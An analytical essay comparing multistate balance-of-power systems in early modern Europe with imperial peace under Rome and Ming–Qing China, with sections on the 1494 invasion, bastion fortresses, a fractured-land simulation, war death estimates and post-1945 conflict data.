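Limited war of this kind depended on everyone fighting by the same conventions. During the 1494 campaign, a Milanese commander told his Neapolitan opponent through a herald that he would follow "Italian" rules. His French allies had made no such promise and were used to surprise attacks, giving no quarter and violence against civilians.

### The invasion of 1494

Charles VIII of France had inherited a claim to Naples, and Ludovico Sforza, who governed Milan and was on bad terms with the Neapolitan king, encouraged him to pursue it. Charles crossed the Alps in September 1494 with a train of siege guns and an army, including Swiss mercenaries, that Weapons and Warfare, a military-history blog, puts at 25,000 men. The five members of the old league could have fielded up to 40,000 men if each had matched Venice's quota, but they never assembled that army. Milan sided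 with Charles, Venice stayed neutral, Florence opened its gates, and the pope let the French through Rome. Charles entered Naples in February 1495 without fighting a major battle.

His guns help explain the speed. Older siege cannon were huge, fired stone balls and moved at the pace of an ox cart. The French guns were lighter, cast in bronze, and fired iron balls. Horses pulled them on wheeled carriages, so they could keep up with the army and begin firing soon after they arrived. Italian town walls were tall, to stop men with ladders, but fairly thin, and iron shot aimed at the base brought them down. The castle of Monte San Giovanni, on the Neapolitan frontier, had a reputation for withstanding long sieges, but the French took it within a day and killed the garrison.

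The other powers did then balance against Charles. In March 1495 Venice, Milan and the pope formed a new league with Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor, and Charles had to fight his way home. But the league succeeded by bringing in two more powers far larger than any Italian state. A new French king seized Milan in 1499, and Spain had conquered Naples by 1504. When the Italian Wars ended in 1559, Spain held both Milan and Naples, and Florence was a duchy in the Spanish orbit. Only Venice and the papacy remained independent powers, on a smaller scale than before. Rospocher (2020), in a review of *The Italian Wars 1494–1559*, calls these the first truly modern wars because armies and heavy artillery left so many dead.

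The guns sped up the French advance, but they do not explain why the Italian balance never recovered. Italian states soon bought similar cannon, but they remained divided and could not match the population of France, which was larger than that of all Italy. Tilly (1994), in *Entanglements of European Cities and States*, stresses that France had only recently regained its strength after the plague and the Hundred Years' War. The five Italian powers had balanced one another well enough for forty years, when no larger power was free to intervene in force or wanted to. Some of the five had nonetheless been inviting larger powers in since the 1450s.

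### The angled fortress

Within a generation, engineers had redesigned fortifications to withstand the new guns. They replaced the high stone wall with a low, very thick rampart of earth faced with brick or stone, sunk behind a wide ditch so that attackers had little to aim at. The earth absorbed shot that had shattered masonry. At intervals they built bastions, large arrow-shaped platforms that jutted out from the wall. A round tower leaves ground at its foot that the defenders cannot hit, but guns on each angled bastion could sweep the faces of its neighbours, so no part of the ditch was safe for an assault party.

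An attacker now had to surround the town, dig zigzag trenches towards it and bring guns forward by stages, which could take months. A field victory no longer left a whole country open to the invader. Europe's military technology had favoured the attacker in the 1490s, but by the middle of the next century it favoured the defender wherever engineers had built the new fortifications. These fortifications were also recognisably defensive in Jervis's terms, although a fortified town near the frontier could supply an invading army.

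Protection on this scale was expensive. Geoffrey Parker recounts in *The Military Revolution* (1988) that the pope planned to ring Rome with 18 bastions but gave up in 1542, when a single one had cost 44,000 ducats. Siena spent so much on new fortifications in the 1550s that it had no money left for a relief army when it was attacked, and the fortifications were still unfinished. The city surrendered in 1555 after a long siege, and Florence absorbed it. The technology was available to any government that could hire an engineer, but large states could afford it more easily than small ones.

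Parker also argues that the fortress made armies larger, because besiegers had to man long lines around each town while garrisons tied down thousands more soldiers. Other military historians, including John Lynn, think growing wealth and populations explain more of the increase. Either way, wars became longer and costlier, and states had to keep raising money for them.

### How much the great powers fought

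Jack Levy's *War in the Modern Great Power System* (1983), still the standard count, lists 119 wars between 1495 and 1975 involving at least one great power, 64 of them with great powers on both sides. Wars between great powers were most frequent in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when they were under way in most years. Such wars later became rarer and, on average, much deadlier.

Levy measures a war's severity by soldiers' deaths. He attributes about 2.1 million to the Thirty Years' War (1618–48), 1.25 million to the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–13) and 2.5 million to the wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France (1792–1815). These figures exclude civilians, and he leaves out civil and colonial wars.

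The Thirty Years' War began as a revolt in Bohemia against the Habsburg emperor and drew in Denmark, Sweden, Spain and France, which fought much of it on German soil. Armies took their supplies from the local population, and hunger and disease killed many more people than weapons did. In 1940 the historian Günther Franz calculated that the German countryside had lost about 40 per cent of its people and the towns a third. S. H. Steinberg replied in the 1960s that the population had not fallen at all. Most later estimates of the loss are between 15 and 35 per cent.

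Averaged over thirty years, that range is an annual loss of 500 to about 1,170 people per 100,000. The death rate was lower, because some of these people had fled and part of the fall came from a shortage of births. Some regions lost more than half their people, while much of the north-west escaped and England took no part in most of the fighting. Even at the low end, it was one of the worst disasters in European history, and it happened in a system with many powers and no hegemon.

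### Two coalitions

Louis XIV of France was the strongest ruler in Europe for most of his reign, and England, the Dutch Republic and Austria fought him together twice. The second war began because the last Habsburg king of Spain had left his whole empire to Louis's grandson. The allies wanted an Austrian prince on the Spanish throne instead. In 1711 that prince unexpectedly inherited Austria. If the allies won outright, he would rule both, and the British government decided that this was as bad as a French Spain. It opened separate talks with Louis. The treaties of 1713–14 let Louis's grandson keep Spain, on condition that no one ever rule both Spain and France, and gave Austria most of Spain's other European lands.

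Britain helped preserve the balance of power by deserting its allies. It could desert them because it had no land border with France and its only aim on the continent was to prevent any one state from dominating it.

Napoleon came closer to dominance than Louis had, and for almost a decade the coalitions against him failed much as those against Qin had. In 1805 Austria and Russia marched against him with British money, while Prussia stayed out and accepted Hanover from him as a reward. Napoleon defeated the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz, and Austria made peace. The next year Prussia fought him with only distant Russian support and collapsed within weeks. Russia made peace in 1807 and became his ally. Austria fought him again in 1809, without another great power on the continent as an ally, and lost again. Each government had either hoped that another would do the fighting or decided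 too late that none would.

Napoleon lost most of his army when he invaded Russia in 1812. Prussia changed sides early in 1813. Austria offered to mediate, then joined the coalition in August after Napoleon refused its terms. Napoleon tended to win when he commanded in person, so the coalition then agreed that any army that met him would retreat while the others attacked his marshals. The marshals lost, his German allies began to leave him, and in October more than 300,000 coalition soldiers converged on about 200,000 French at Leipzig and beat them.

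The allies could still have split. They disagreed about Poland and about how much of France's gains to leave to Napoleon, who hoped to divide them by offering separate terms. In March 1814 Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria signed the Treaty of Chaumont. Each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and to make no separate peace, Britain added £5 million in subsidies, and all four agreed to defend the settlement for twenty years. The treaty could not force a government to keep these promises, but the subsidies rewarded those who stayed, and all four had learned from experience that a separate peace with Napoleon gave them little security. Paris fell before the end of March.

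The allies also benefited from having time to copy France. They were slow to adopt its mass conscription, which meant arming their own subjects. Prussia reformed its army only after its heavy defeat in 1806 and adopted general conscription in 1813. France had the more powerful system for twenty years, but its rivals survived long enough to imitate it because Russia was vast, the sea protected Britain, and Napoleon's peace terms weakened Austria and Prussia without abolishing them. Qin's rivals had also reformed, but they lost their land before they could use their reforms together.

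### The powers that survived

Europe did well on system stability, since no state absorbed the other leading powers between 1494 and 1815. Spain, Sweden and the Dutch Republic declined but survived as smaller powers, while Russia and Prussia became leading ones. At Vienna in 1815, the allies left France with roughly the borders it had held before the revolutionary wars, because they wanted it as a counterweight.

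Smaller states fared worse than large ones. In 1797 Napoleon abolished the Republic of Venice, which had lasted for a thousand years, and traded it to Austria. Germany had some 300 self-governing territories in 1789, and the German Confederation of 1815 had about 40 members. In *The Formation of National States in Western Europe* (1975), Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

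A balance of power among strong states can coexist with the destruction of weaker ones. Efforts to maintain that balance helped destroy Poland, which was not a small state. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves in three stages between 1772 and 1795. Each feared that another would take too much, so they agreed to expand together by taking land from a neighbour that could not resist.

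### The fractured-land model

Geography may explain some of this. The geographer Jared Diamond argued in the 1990s that mountains, forests and a ragged coastline had divided Europe into separate regions, whereas China's plains and rivers made it easy to unite. Critics replied that China is more mountainous than Europe. About a third of the land in its traditional farming provinces lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe. Hui objected that geographical explanations made the outcome look inevitable.

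In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues used a simulation to address the dispute. They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagonal cells with a radius of 28 kilometres, about as far as a person can walk in a day. "China" has 1,415 cells and western "Europe" 1,285. Every cell starts as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs for 500 five-year periods, up to AD 1500.

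Each cell has a productivity, based on the calories its best local cereal could yield, and an obstacle score that rises with rugged terrain and extreme heat or cold. Wars start because land is worth taking, so in every period a cell enters a border conflict with a probability equal to its productivity divided by that of the richest cell anywhere. Its opponent is one of its neighbours, and richer neighbours are more likely to be chosen. If one neighbour yields twice as much as each of the other five, it has a two in seven chance of being the opponent. Cells can also fight across up to about 330 kilometres of sea, but do so much less often.

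If both cells belong to the same state, nothing happens. If they belong to different states i and j, state i wins with probability

π_i = Y_i / (Y_i + Y_j) × 1 / (1 + g)

where Y is the total productivity of all the cells a state controls and g is the obstacle score of the harder of the two contested cells. On flat, temperate ground g is zero and somebody always wins. Two equal states have even odds, and a state with three times its opponent's resources wins three times in four. In the calibration, g is 2 for a cell that is more rugged than 90 per cent of the others. There, two equal states each win one time in six, and the other four fights in six end in stalemate. The state with a threefold advantage wins only one in four. The researchers took this value from a military historian's estimate that difficult ground roughly doubles a defender's strength.

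The winner takes only the contested cell, but the added resources improve its odds in the next war. States can also shrink, because in each period a border cell may secede. Secession is more likely if the cell is rugged or its state has a long frontier. With the chosen settings, a single state covering all of Europe would lose about 90 cells to secession every 250 years, and one covering China about 22, because Europe's shape gives it a much longer border.

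Since chance decides every war, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ran each version 30 times. They measured unification by squaring each state's share of a region's cells and adding the squares. One state that holds everything scores 1, and five equal states score 0.2. In the basic version, China passes 0.5 after about 300 periods, around AD 500, and approaches 1 by the end, when Europe is still at about 0.2.

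They then switched off one possible cause after another.

| Version | Terrain, climate and sea barriers | Productivity of land | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | On | Varies | China unites, Europe stays divided |
| Fewer obstacles | Climate off | Varies | China unites first, Europe ends less divided than before |
| No obstacles | All off | Varies | China unites first, Europe follows some centuries later |
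| Uniform land | On | Equal everywhere | Almost the same as the basic version |
| Neither | All off | Equal everywhere | Both unite at a similar pace |

When all land is equally productive, topographic barriers alone still lead China to unite and Europe to stay divided, so topography is sufficient for the contrast. It is not necessary for China's lead, because China still unites sooner without the barriers. Its best farmland lies together in the north, while Europe's is scattered. The difference in pace disappears only when both the barriers and the differences in land productivity are removed. However, Europe does eventually unite without barriers, so the location of productive land alone explains Europe's delay better than its lasting division.

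This also answers the objection about China's mountains. Most of them lie in the south and west, around the edge of the northern plain, and a state that unites the plain has more resources than any rival. The Alps and the Pyrenees, by contrast, separate regions that could each support a strong state. Even when the simulation started with an empire of Charlemagne's size in Europe and China split into seven states, China still ended up more united than Europe.

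### What the model leaves out

States in this model do not form alliances, choose targets or carry out reforms, so it includes neither balancing nor anything like the strategies that Hui describes. Military technology never changes. The simulation also stops in 1500, just after Charles VIII crossed the Alps, so Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues are extending its logic beyond the period they simulated when they apply it to the failures of Louis XIV and Napoleon.

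They left strategy out mainly because it would have made the computation unmanageable, and they conjecture that including it would strengthen their result. Europe's separate centres of power could form coalitions against a leader. In China, they suggest, weaker states had no comparable base from which to resist whoever held the north, so they tended to join that power instead. The record of the Warring States period fits this poorly, since coalitions beat both Qi and Qin. Geography may have made such coalitions harder to form in China, but it can hardly have ruled them out.

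The model's timing is also a problem. Qin completed its conquest in 221 BC, about 700 years before the simulated China is even half united by this measure. The researchers reply that much of the south remained outside effective Chinese control for centuries, and that Yunnan came in only in 1276. That is true, but Qin had defeated the other six large states long before then, and the model does not reproduce how quickly it did so.

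The basic version fails outside Eurasia, where it puts large empires in sub-Saharan Africa, Argentina and the eastern United States before 1500. The results improve when the researchers lower the value of tropical farmland, delay the start of conquest in Africa and let maize spread slowly through the Americas. Each correction has historical support, but they chose it after seeing what had gone wrong. The results for Europe and China did not change when they tried other crop data and other rules for starting wars.

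In the model's terms, the angled fortress raised the obstacle score of flat ground. The Low Countries have no mountains, yet belts of fortified towns there slowed French armies and their enemies for generations. Earlier, the siege guns of 1494 had made Italy's hill castles less of an obstacle. Barriers depend partly on what people can build and what weapons they can bring against it, so a model with fixed terrain and technology cannot represent a decade in which barriers suddenly stop working.

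### Competition and invention

Several economic historians believe that Europe's political divisions made it rich. Joel Mokyr describes a competitive market for ideas. Nobody had authority over the whole continent, so a thinker whose ruler or church objected to his work could look for a patron or a printer across the border. Walter Scheidel adds that governments under military pressure had to improve their taxation, credit and administration or lose ground. In China, by contrast, an emperor could discourage unwelcome ideas throughout his realm, and the civil service examinations drew the ablest young men into studying the Confucian classics.

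Philip Hoffman applies the argument to weapons, comparing European politics to a tournament in which rulers spent heavily on war, learned from each campaign and copied what worked for their enemies. The rapid response to the siege gun fits this comparison well, as does the fate of Siena, since such a tournament eliminates competitors that cannot keep paying for war.

Division alone did not produce these effects. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues point out that Southeast Asia was more fragmented than Europe, with small and fragile states, but had no industrial revolution. Europe's middle-sized states were large enough to support universities, armies and markets, and close enough in strength that none could subdue the rest. Some small states, such as Venice and the Dutch Republic, also became rich enough to hire the armies and fleets that kept them independent. However, the comparison cannot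 establish how much political division mattered, because there was only one industrial revolution and Europe also differed from China in law, religion and overseas trade.

Unity was also risky, because the collapse of a single government could ruin everyone it ruled at once. A study by the economists Ko, Koyama and Sng found that after the fall of Rome, China's population and output fluctuated more than Europe's. Europe's disasters, though terrible in Germany, usually spared other regions.

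The gains and losses also fell on different people. The peasants who starved in the 1630s died too early to benefit from the steam engine, and most of the towns that lost their independence had no say in the competition between states. From the sixteenth century, European states used the heavily armed ships they had developed against people in Asia, Africa and the Americas, and Levy's totals do not include those deaths.

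## Imperial peace in Rome and China

Europe's powers stayed independent but were frequently at war. A hegemon might have prevented much of the fighting, but evidence for that has to come mainly from older empires, since the modern world has had only one unipolar period, under the United States after 1991. Rome is the favourite example. In 1776 the historian Edward Gibbon judged that the human race had never been happier or more prosperous than between AD 96 and 180, when one government ruled the whole Mediterranean. Historians usually date the Pax Romana, or Roman peace, from Augustus's settlement of 27 BC to the death of Marcus Aurelius in 180.

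### How Rome kept order

Rome kept its provinces from fighting one another by allowing none of them an army of its own. In the late republic, soldiers had looked to their generals for land and loot. Augustus kept about 28 permanent legions that swore loyalty to him, and he set up a treasury, funded by taxes on inheritances and auction sales, to pay soldiers when they retired. With auxiliary troops from the provinces, the army had perhaps 300,000 men for an empire of about 50 million people.

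Most Roman troops were on the Rhine, the Danube and the eastern frontier. The Jewish historian Josephus has King Agrippa II warn would-be rebels in AD 66 that 1,200 soldiers kept all of Gaul quiet, and that the 500 cities of the province of Asia obeyed a governor who had no garrison. Josephus composed the speech himself, but the interior did have few troops. A province that rebelled could expect to face several legions from elsewhere, and its neighbours had no forces to send in support.

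City councils did most everyday governing. Local landowners collected taxes and policed the streets, and in return Rome protected their property and gradually opened citizenship and high office to them. Cities that had once fought over boundaries now took their disputes to the governor. In AD 59 a quarrel at a gladiatorial show in Pompeii ended with the townspeople killing many visitors from nearby Nuceria. Two independent cities could have gone to war over this, but under Roman rule the Senate responded by banning such shows at Pompeii for ten years and exiling the organiser.

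### What the Roman peace leaves out

Rome had to conquer its provinces before it could pacify them. Plutarch claimed that Julius Caesar's campaigns in Gaul, which ended a generation before the Pax Romana began, killed a million people and enslaved another million. The numbers are suspiciously round, but Caesar had already broken Gaul by the time 1,200 soldiers could control it. Conquest also continued under the emperors, who invaded Britain in AD 43 and annexed Dacia, roughly modern Romania, in 106. By custom the Romans shut the gates of Janus, a shrine in the city, when they were at peace everywhere. Augustus boasted that the Senate had voted to shut them three times in the more than forty years he led the state. A later emperor, Marcus Aurelius, spent most of his last twelve years fighting on the Danube.

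Ancient historians reported enormous death tolls for the largest revolts and for the one great civil war of the period.

| Conflict | Date (AD) | Deaths claimed | Ancient author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudica's revolt in Britain | 60–61 | 150,000 | Tacitus |
| Civil war after Nero's death | 69 | 140,000 | Cassius Dio |
| Siege of Jerusalem | 70 | 1,100,000 | Josephus |
| Jewish revolts in Cyrene and Cyprus | 115–117 | 460,000 | Cassius Dio |
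| Bar Kokhba's revolt in Judaea | 132–135 | 580,000 | Cassius Dio |

These claims add up to about 2.4 million deaths in two centuries, or roughly 24 a year for every 100,000 inhabitants. Levy's figures for three European wars between 1618 and 1815 total 5.85 million soldiers' deaths. If Europe had about 130 million people on average, that is 23 a year per 100,000. The European figure leaves out civilians and every other war of the period, whereas the Roman one includes civilians and is almost certainly exaggerated, since Jerusalem could hardly have held a million people. Rome therefore probably had a lower rate of violent death inside its frontiers than early modern Europe, although nobody can count the people its armies killed beyond those frontiers. The deaths inside were also spread very unevenly. Three of the five conflicts in the table were between Rome and its Jewish subjects, while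 much of the interior saw no war for generations.

The civil war of 69 exposed a weakness in the system, which had no law of succession. Nero killed himself in June 68 without an heir, and the Senate recognised Galba, the governor of a Spanish province. The legions on the Rhine proclaimed Vitellius, the guard in Rome murdered Galba in favour of Otho, and the eastern and Danube armies backed Vespasian, who won. Tacitus wrote that these events had revealed a secret of the empire, that an emperor could be made outside Rome. The next civil war of similar scale came more than 120 years later.

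In the third century such wars became almost continuous. Between 235 and 284 the armies proclaimed more than twenty emperors, and most died violently, often killed by their own troops. The Persians captured the emperor Valerian in 260. A separate line of emperors ruled Gaul, Britain and for a time Spain until 274, while Palmyra, a trading city in Syria, took over much of the east. Epidemics also killed many people in these decades, and there is no reliable figure for deaths in the wars. Averages for the Pax Romana leave out these decades because historians end the period in 180.

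### Two wars in 473 years

Kang makes the boldest claim for peace under a hegemon in *East Asian International Relations*, which argues that China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan had generally clear borders and seldom fought one another before the Western powers arrived. *The Puzzle*, which opens his book *East Asia Before the West* (2010), dates this peace from 1368, when the Ming dynasty began, to 1841, during the first Opium War. Kang counts two wars among the four states in that time: China's invasion and occupation of Vietnam from 1407 to 1428, and Japan's invasion of Korea from 1592 to 1598. Turchin, in *Pax Sinica (AD 1368–1841)*, a review of the book, contrasts this with Europe, where most states disappeared over roughly the same centuries.

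Kang credits the peace to the tribute system, a set of rules that ranked states unequally but left the lower ones largely free to run their own affairs. A new king in Vietnam or Korea asked the Chinese emperor for investiture, a formal recognition of his title. He also sent tribute missions to Beijing, where diplomats and scholars exchanged gifts and news and discussed business. In *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy*, Kang, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) report that Vietnam sent 74 of these missions to the Ming and 42 to the Qing, the dynasty that followed. They argue that under this system China credibly promised not to exploit states that accepted its authority. If so, the system solved a commitment problem that should be especially hard for a hegemon, since no one can punish it for breaking its word.

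The Japanese invasion of Korea gives this some support. The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi landed more than 160,000 men there as a first step toward conquering China. The Ming sent an army of over 100,000 to help the Koreans and took no territory when the Japanese withdrew.

The invasion also killed nearly two million Koreans, a fifth of the population, according to the historian Sheila Miyoshi Jager, quoted in Dispatches from Turtle Island's *The Imjin Wars in Korea* (2023). Spread over Kang's whole period, those deaths would average 42 a year per 100,000 people. Even if Korea had been at peace in every other year, its average would be higher than the one the ancient authors' claims imply for the Roman empire.

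### Which neighbours, years and wars to count

Hui (2023), in *‘Getting Asia right’*, notes that Kang counts only two of the six major wars his own book names. The other four are the Manchu conquest of China (1618–44), the Manchu invasions of Korea (1627 and 1637), the conquest of Xinjiang (1690 and 1757) and the Opium War. Kang leaves out the invasions of Korea because the Manchus were then "nomads" rather than one of the Confucian states that had adopted Chinese institutions. But he treats them as the leaders of that Confucian order once they had conquered China and ruled it as the Qing dynasty.

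The list also omits the Qing expedition into Vietnam in 1788, after rebels had overthrown the Vietnamese king. According to Chinese records, the force numbered 8,000, of whom 5,000 returned. Vietnamese records claim that 200,000 came and suffered a crushing defeat. *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, an earlier conference paper (Hui, 2017), adds this war to Kang's two and concedes that three in 474 years still looks very peaceful.

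| What counts, 1368–1841 | Total |
|---|---|
| Wars among the four states, as Kang counts them | 2 |
| The same, with the expedition of 1788 | 3 |
| All major wars on Kang's list, with 1788 | 7 |
| Conflicts of any size on China's northern and western frontiers | More than 250 |

The choice of years also affects the result. China had ruled northern Vietnam and northern Korea under the Han dynasty, and later emperors repeatedly tried to recover them. The Sui attacked the Korean kingdom of Koguryo between 598 and 614, and the Tang destroyed it in 668. The Song invaded Vietnam in 981 and 1077. Kang cites the border that China and Vietnam agreed in about 1079 as a sign of stable relations, but they agreed it only after the second invasion failed.

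*The Rise and Fall of the Confucian Long Peace* (Gigante, Stone and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter period, from 1598, when Japan left Korea, to 1894, when China and Japan went to war over Korea. A period chosen to fall between two wars is bound to look more peaceful than the centuries around it.

Hui also doubts that shared culture explains the peace that did exist. In her 2017 account, Chinese rulers learned to leave Vietnam and Korea alone because invading them took so many resources. The Sui campaigns against Koguryo took grain, labour and animals from the countryside in years of flood and drought, and the revolts that followed brought down the dynasty. At the height of their power, the Ming annexed Vietnam, but they lost to guerrilla forces and withdrew 86,000 men. As in Fearon's model, the heavy losses from war left room for a deal. Sending a tribute mission took little from Vietnam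 and let the Ming withdraw with dignity.

The weaker states acted more from calculation than from reverence. King T'aejong of Korea told his officials to serve the Ming faithfully while strengthening the fortifications and storing supplies. Vietnamese rulers called themselves kings in letters to Beijing and emperors at home.

### Kang's answers

Kang calls the conflict between the four states and the peoples of the steppe "endemic", and he limits his argument to relations among established states. This is a fair defence of his thesis as he states it. But a hegemonic peace that covers only three of China's neighbours is a much smaller achievement than the phrase suggests, and it leaves out the peoples China fought most.

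In later work, Kang and colleagues (2018) also used a broader count, coding 279 violent incidents in a Vietnamese court history covering 1365 to 1789 and including the fighting of 1788–89 as a war. They found interstate war in either 27 or 39 of those years, as their text and table give different figures. China makes up only 8 per cent of the participants recorded, and most entries for interstate war date from the Ming occupation. They conclude that Vietnamese rulers worried far more about enemies at home than abroad.

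About two-thirds of the incidents were internal. Revolts occurred in 56 years and struggles over the throne in 64, so a change of dynasty was a greater danger to Vietnamese peasants than China was. Kang and colleagues say their data cannot show whether hierarchy causes peace. China and Vietnam were in a tributary relationship throughout the period, so there are no years without one for comparison.

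The remaining disagreement is over whether power or culture explains the stability. Kang, Shaw and Fu (2016), in *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841*, attribute it to a shared belief in the hierarchy, and not simply to China's greater strength. But when the host of ChinaTalk suggested in an interview that China's constant predominance had made that shared understanding possible, Kang agreed. He argues that small states next to an enormous one had to work out how to live with it. This seems right, so the case offers little reassurance about a system in which several states are close in strength.

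### The steppe frontier

Turchin's figure of more than 250 conflicts on China's northern and western frontiers comes to about one every two years. It includes everything from border skirmishes to the conquest of China itself, and he does not break it down by dynasty. For the Ming alone, Iain Johnston's *Cultural Realism* (1995) reports an average of 1.12 external wars a year, against enemies of every kind.

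Broadstreet's *Why War Didn't Make the Chinese State* cites Philip Hoffman's estimate that early modern China fought interstate wars in 56 per cent of years, compared with 53 per cent for England and 52 per cent for France. By this measure China, the hegemon, was at war as often as two of Europe's most warlike powers. But many of its wars were border campaigns, and it had many times the population of England or France, most of it far from the steppe, so the risk to an average subject was probably lower.

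Peoples on the other side of the frontier could be wiped out. Hui records that the Han emperor Wu abandoned a policy of treaties with the Xiongnu, the leading steppe power of his day, and that his armies killed or captured 489,500 of them between 133 and 91 BC. The Qing fought the Zunghar Mongols on and off from 1690 and destroyed them in the 1750s. Hui puts the number of victims at 600,000, but that may be the whole Zunghar population, because the nineteenth-century historian Wei Yuan estimated that Qing troops killed 30 per cent of the Zunghars, smallpox killed 40 per cent and 20 per cent fled. There was much less fighting on the frontier afterwards, so anyone counting later wars would credit the Qing with peace there.

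China also had long periods of peace with powers it could not dominate. In 1005 the Song emperor and the ruler of the Khitan state to the north made a treaty that recognised them both as Sons of Heaven, and the peace lasted more than a century. Rome and Persia fought only two short wars between 387 and 502. Neither pair had a hegemon over it, so powerful neighbours could stay largely at peace without one.

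### The An Lushan and Taiping wars

The worst killing in imperial China came when the central government lost control. In 755 An Lushan, a Tang general who commanded about 180,000 troops on the north-eastern frontier, rebelled and marched on the capitals. His son had him killed in 757, but the war lasted until 763. The Tang won by enlisting cavalry from the Uighurs, a steppe people, and by letting several former rebel generals keep their provinces.

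The government registered 52.9 million people in 755 and 16.9 million in 764. Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), took the difference of 36 million as the death toll and ranked the war as the worst atrocity in history relative to world population. Matthew White, whose compilation had supplied the figure, later reduced his estimate to 13 million.

Flight and tax evasion lower a census count, as deaths do. Poor families may become tenants of a landlord who keeps them off the register. Officials die or flee, their papers burn, and provinces that no longer obey the court send no returns. A return from 760 covers only 169 of the empire's more than 300 prefectures. If the missing prefectures had held half the population, their absence alone would have lowered the total by over 26 million. In 807, more than forty years after the war, 71 prefectures were still sending no figures.

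The death toll was surely in the millions, given the length of the war and the accompanying famine. But White's figure of 13 million is also a guess, because no surviving register distinguishes people who died from those who were alive but unregistered.

The Taiping war (1850–1864) began when Hong Xiuquan, a failed examination candidate who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, founded a rival kingdom in southern China. His followers took Nanjing in 1853 and held it for eleven years. The usual estimate is 20 to 30 million deaths, mostly from hunger and disease, in a population of about 430 million. The demographer Cao Shuji has argued for more than 70 million. He used local records to compare the populations of individual prefectures before and after the war, but deaths in such a comparison still have to be separated from flight and lost births.

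National totals are even less useful here than for the Tang. The official population fell from about 432 million in 1851 to about 334 million in 1852, before the rebels had reached Nanjing. The drop of almost 100 million is more than a war could kill in a year, and it happened because the court was receiving fewer provincial reports. Other revolts in the same decades, among the Nian in the north and Muslims in the west, also make it hard to attribute the losses to one war.

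### Frequent wars and rare collapses

Suppose two regions have 50 million people each. One contains several states whose wars kill 50,000 people every year. The other is a single empire with no war deaths at all, except that once in 300 years it collapses and 15 million people die within a decade. (To keep the sums simple, births make up for the losses.)

| | Several states | One empire |
|---|---|---|
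| Deaths in 300 years | 15 million | 15 million |
| Average yearly deaths per 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths in the worst decade | 500,000 | 15 million |
| Share of population lost in that decade | 1% | 30% |

Over fifty years, a person in either region has about a 5 per cent chance of dying in war. Among the several states, that risk is spread evenly over the period. In the empire, five people in six live in peace throughout, and the sixth is caught in a collapse that kills three people in ten. If collapses come at random, about 72 per cent of centuries contain none, and in those centuries the empire looks free of war.

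The two regions are equal on average, but the worst case may still matter more. A region that loses 1 per cent of its people can replace them within a few years. After a loss of 30 per cent, a population growing by half a per cent a year would need about seventy years to recover, and it might lose irrigation works, schools and skilled trades in the meantime. Having several states also gives refugees somewhere to go, unless the war spreads to all of them, as it nearly did in Germany after 1618.

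When real figures are used, the comparison depends on death tolls that nobody knows. If An Lushan's war killed 13 million people, it alone adds about 85 deaths per 100,000 people a year to the average for the 289 years of Tang rule. If it killed 5 million, it adds 33. The usual range of estimates for the Taiping war adds between 17 and 26 to the Qing dynasty's average. Several of these rates match or exceed the 23 a year from Levy's three European wars, though most of the Chinese dead were civilians.

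People died in these wars because unity had failed, as defenders of hegemony can point out, but the government that kept the peace in good decades had also concentrated the armies and tax revenue that the rebels fought for. An average that includes the empire's peaceful years should therefore also include the wars that ended them.

### What an imperial peace required

The peace first required money to pay soldiers, who otherwise looted or chose a new emperor. That money had to come from taxes that peasants could bear even in bad years. The Sui misjudged this limit when they fought in Korea. Third-century Roman emperors met their soldiers' demands by putting less silver in the coins. By about 270 the main silver coin was almost entirely bronze, and prices rose sharply soon afterwards.

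The troops who held the provinces could also start a civil war. An Lushan commanded more than a third of the Tang frontier army when he rebelled, and the court had few good soldiers between his bases and the capital. After a governor on the Rhine rebelled in AD 89 with two legions that shared a camp, the emperor Domitian forbade legions to camp together. Dividing the army made a coup harder but left fewer men in any one place to stop a major invasion.

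Armies had little reason to test their strength when everyone knew who would rule next. From 96 to 180 Rome's emperors adopted their successors, and power changed hands each time without civil war. This was partly luck, because none of them before Marcus Aurelius had a surviving son. He left the throne to his son Commodus, whose murder in 192 led to a contest among four armies.

An empire could spread its troops thinly only while no outside power could match its main army. Parthia, Rome's eastern neighbour, was often divided. The Persian dynasty that replaced it in the 220s was more aggressive, and each legion that went east to meet it left a gap on the Rhine or the Danube.

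People who gained little from the peace bore many of its burdens. Taxes from Rome's quieter provinces supported legions hundreds of miles away, and Roman conquests supplied slaves to households in the interior. The Ming demanded both people and goods from Korea as tribute. After invading Korea in 1637, the Manchus took two of its princes hostage, required it to supply troops for their wars, and forbade it to build fortifications.

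## Two superpowers and then one, 1945 to 2026

Yearly estimates of war deaths worldwide begin only in 1946, and they cover two distributions of power. Until about 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union led rival blocs in a bipolar order. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the US was so far ahead of every other state that most scholars called the order unipolar. If the number of leading powers predicts how much people fight, war deaths should differ between the two periods.

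The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) keeps the standard count of armed conflicts. It lists a conflict for any year in which fighting between two organised sides, at least one of them a government, kills at least 25 people. It reports 65 such conflicts in 2025, the most in any year since 1946 (UCDP 2026). *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026) puts the battle deaths in them at about 153,000. Our World in Data gives around half a million deaths for some years of the early Cold War.

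| Period | Conflicts involving a government | Battle deaths in a year | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst years of the early Cold War | About 20 | About 500,000 | 20 |
| Typical year of the 1990s | 40 to 50 | Under 100,000 | Under 2 |
| 2025 | 65 | About 153,000 | 1.9 |

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) lists 65 conflicts in 2025, a record, but battle deaths per head were about a tenth of those in the worst Cold War years. Eight of the conflicts were between states, also a record, though that count includes brief clashes such as those between Thailand and Cambodia and between India and Pakistan. Russia's war in Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people, about 62 per cent of all battle deaths that year.

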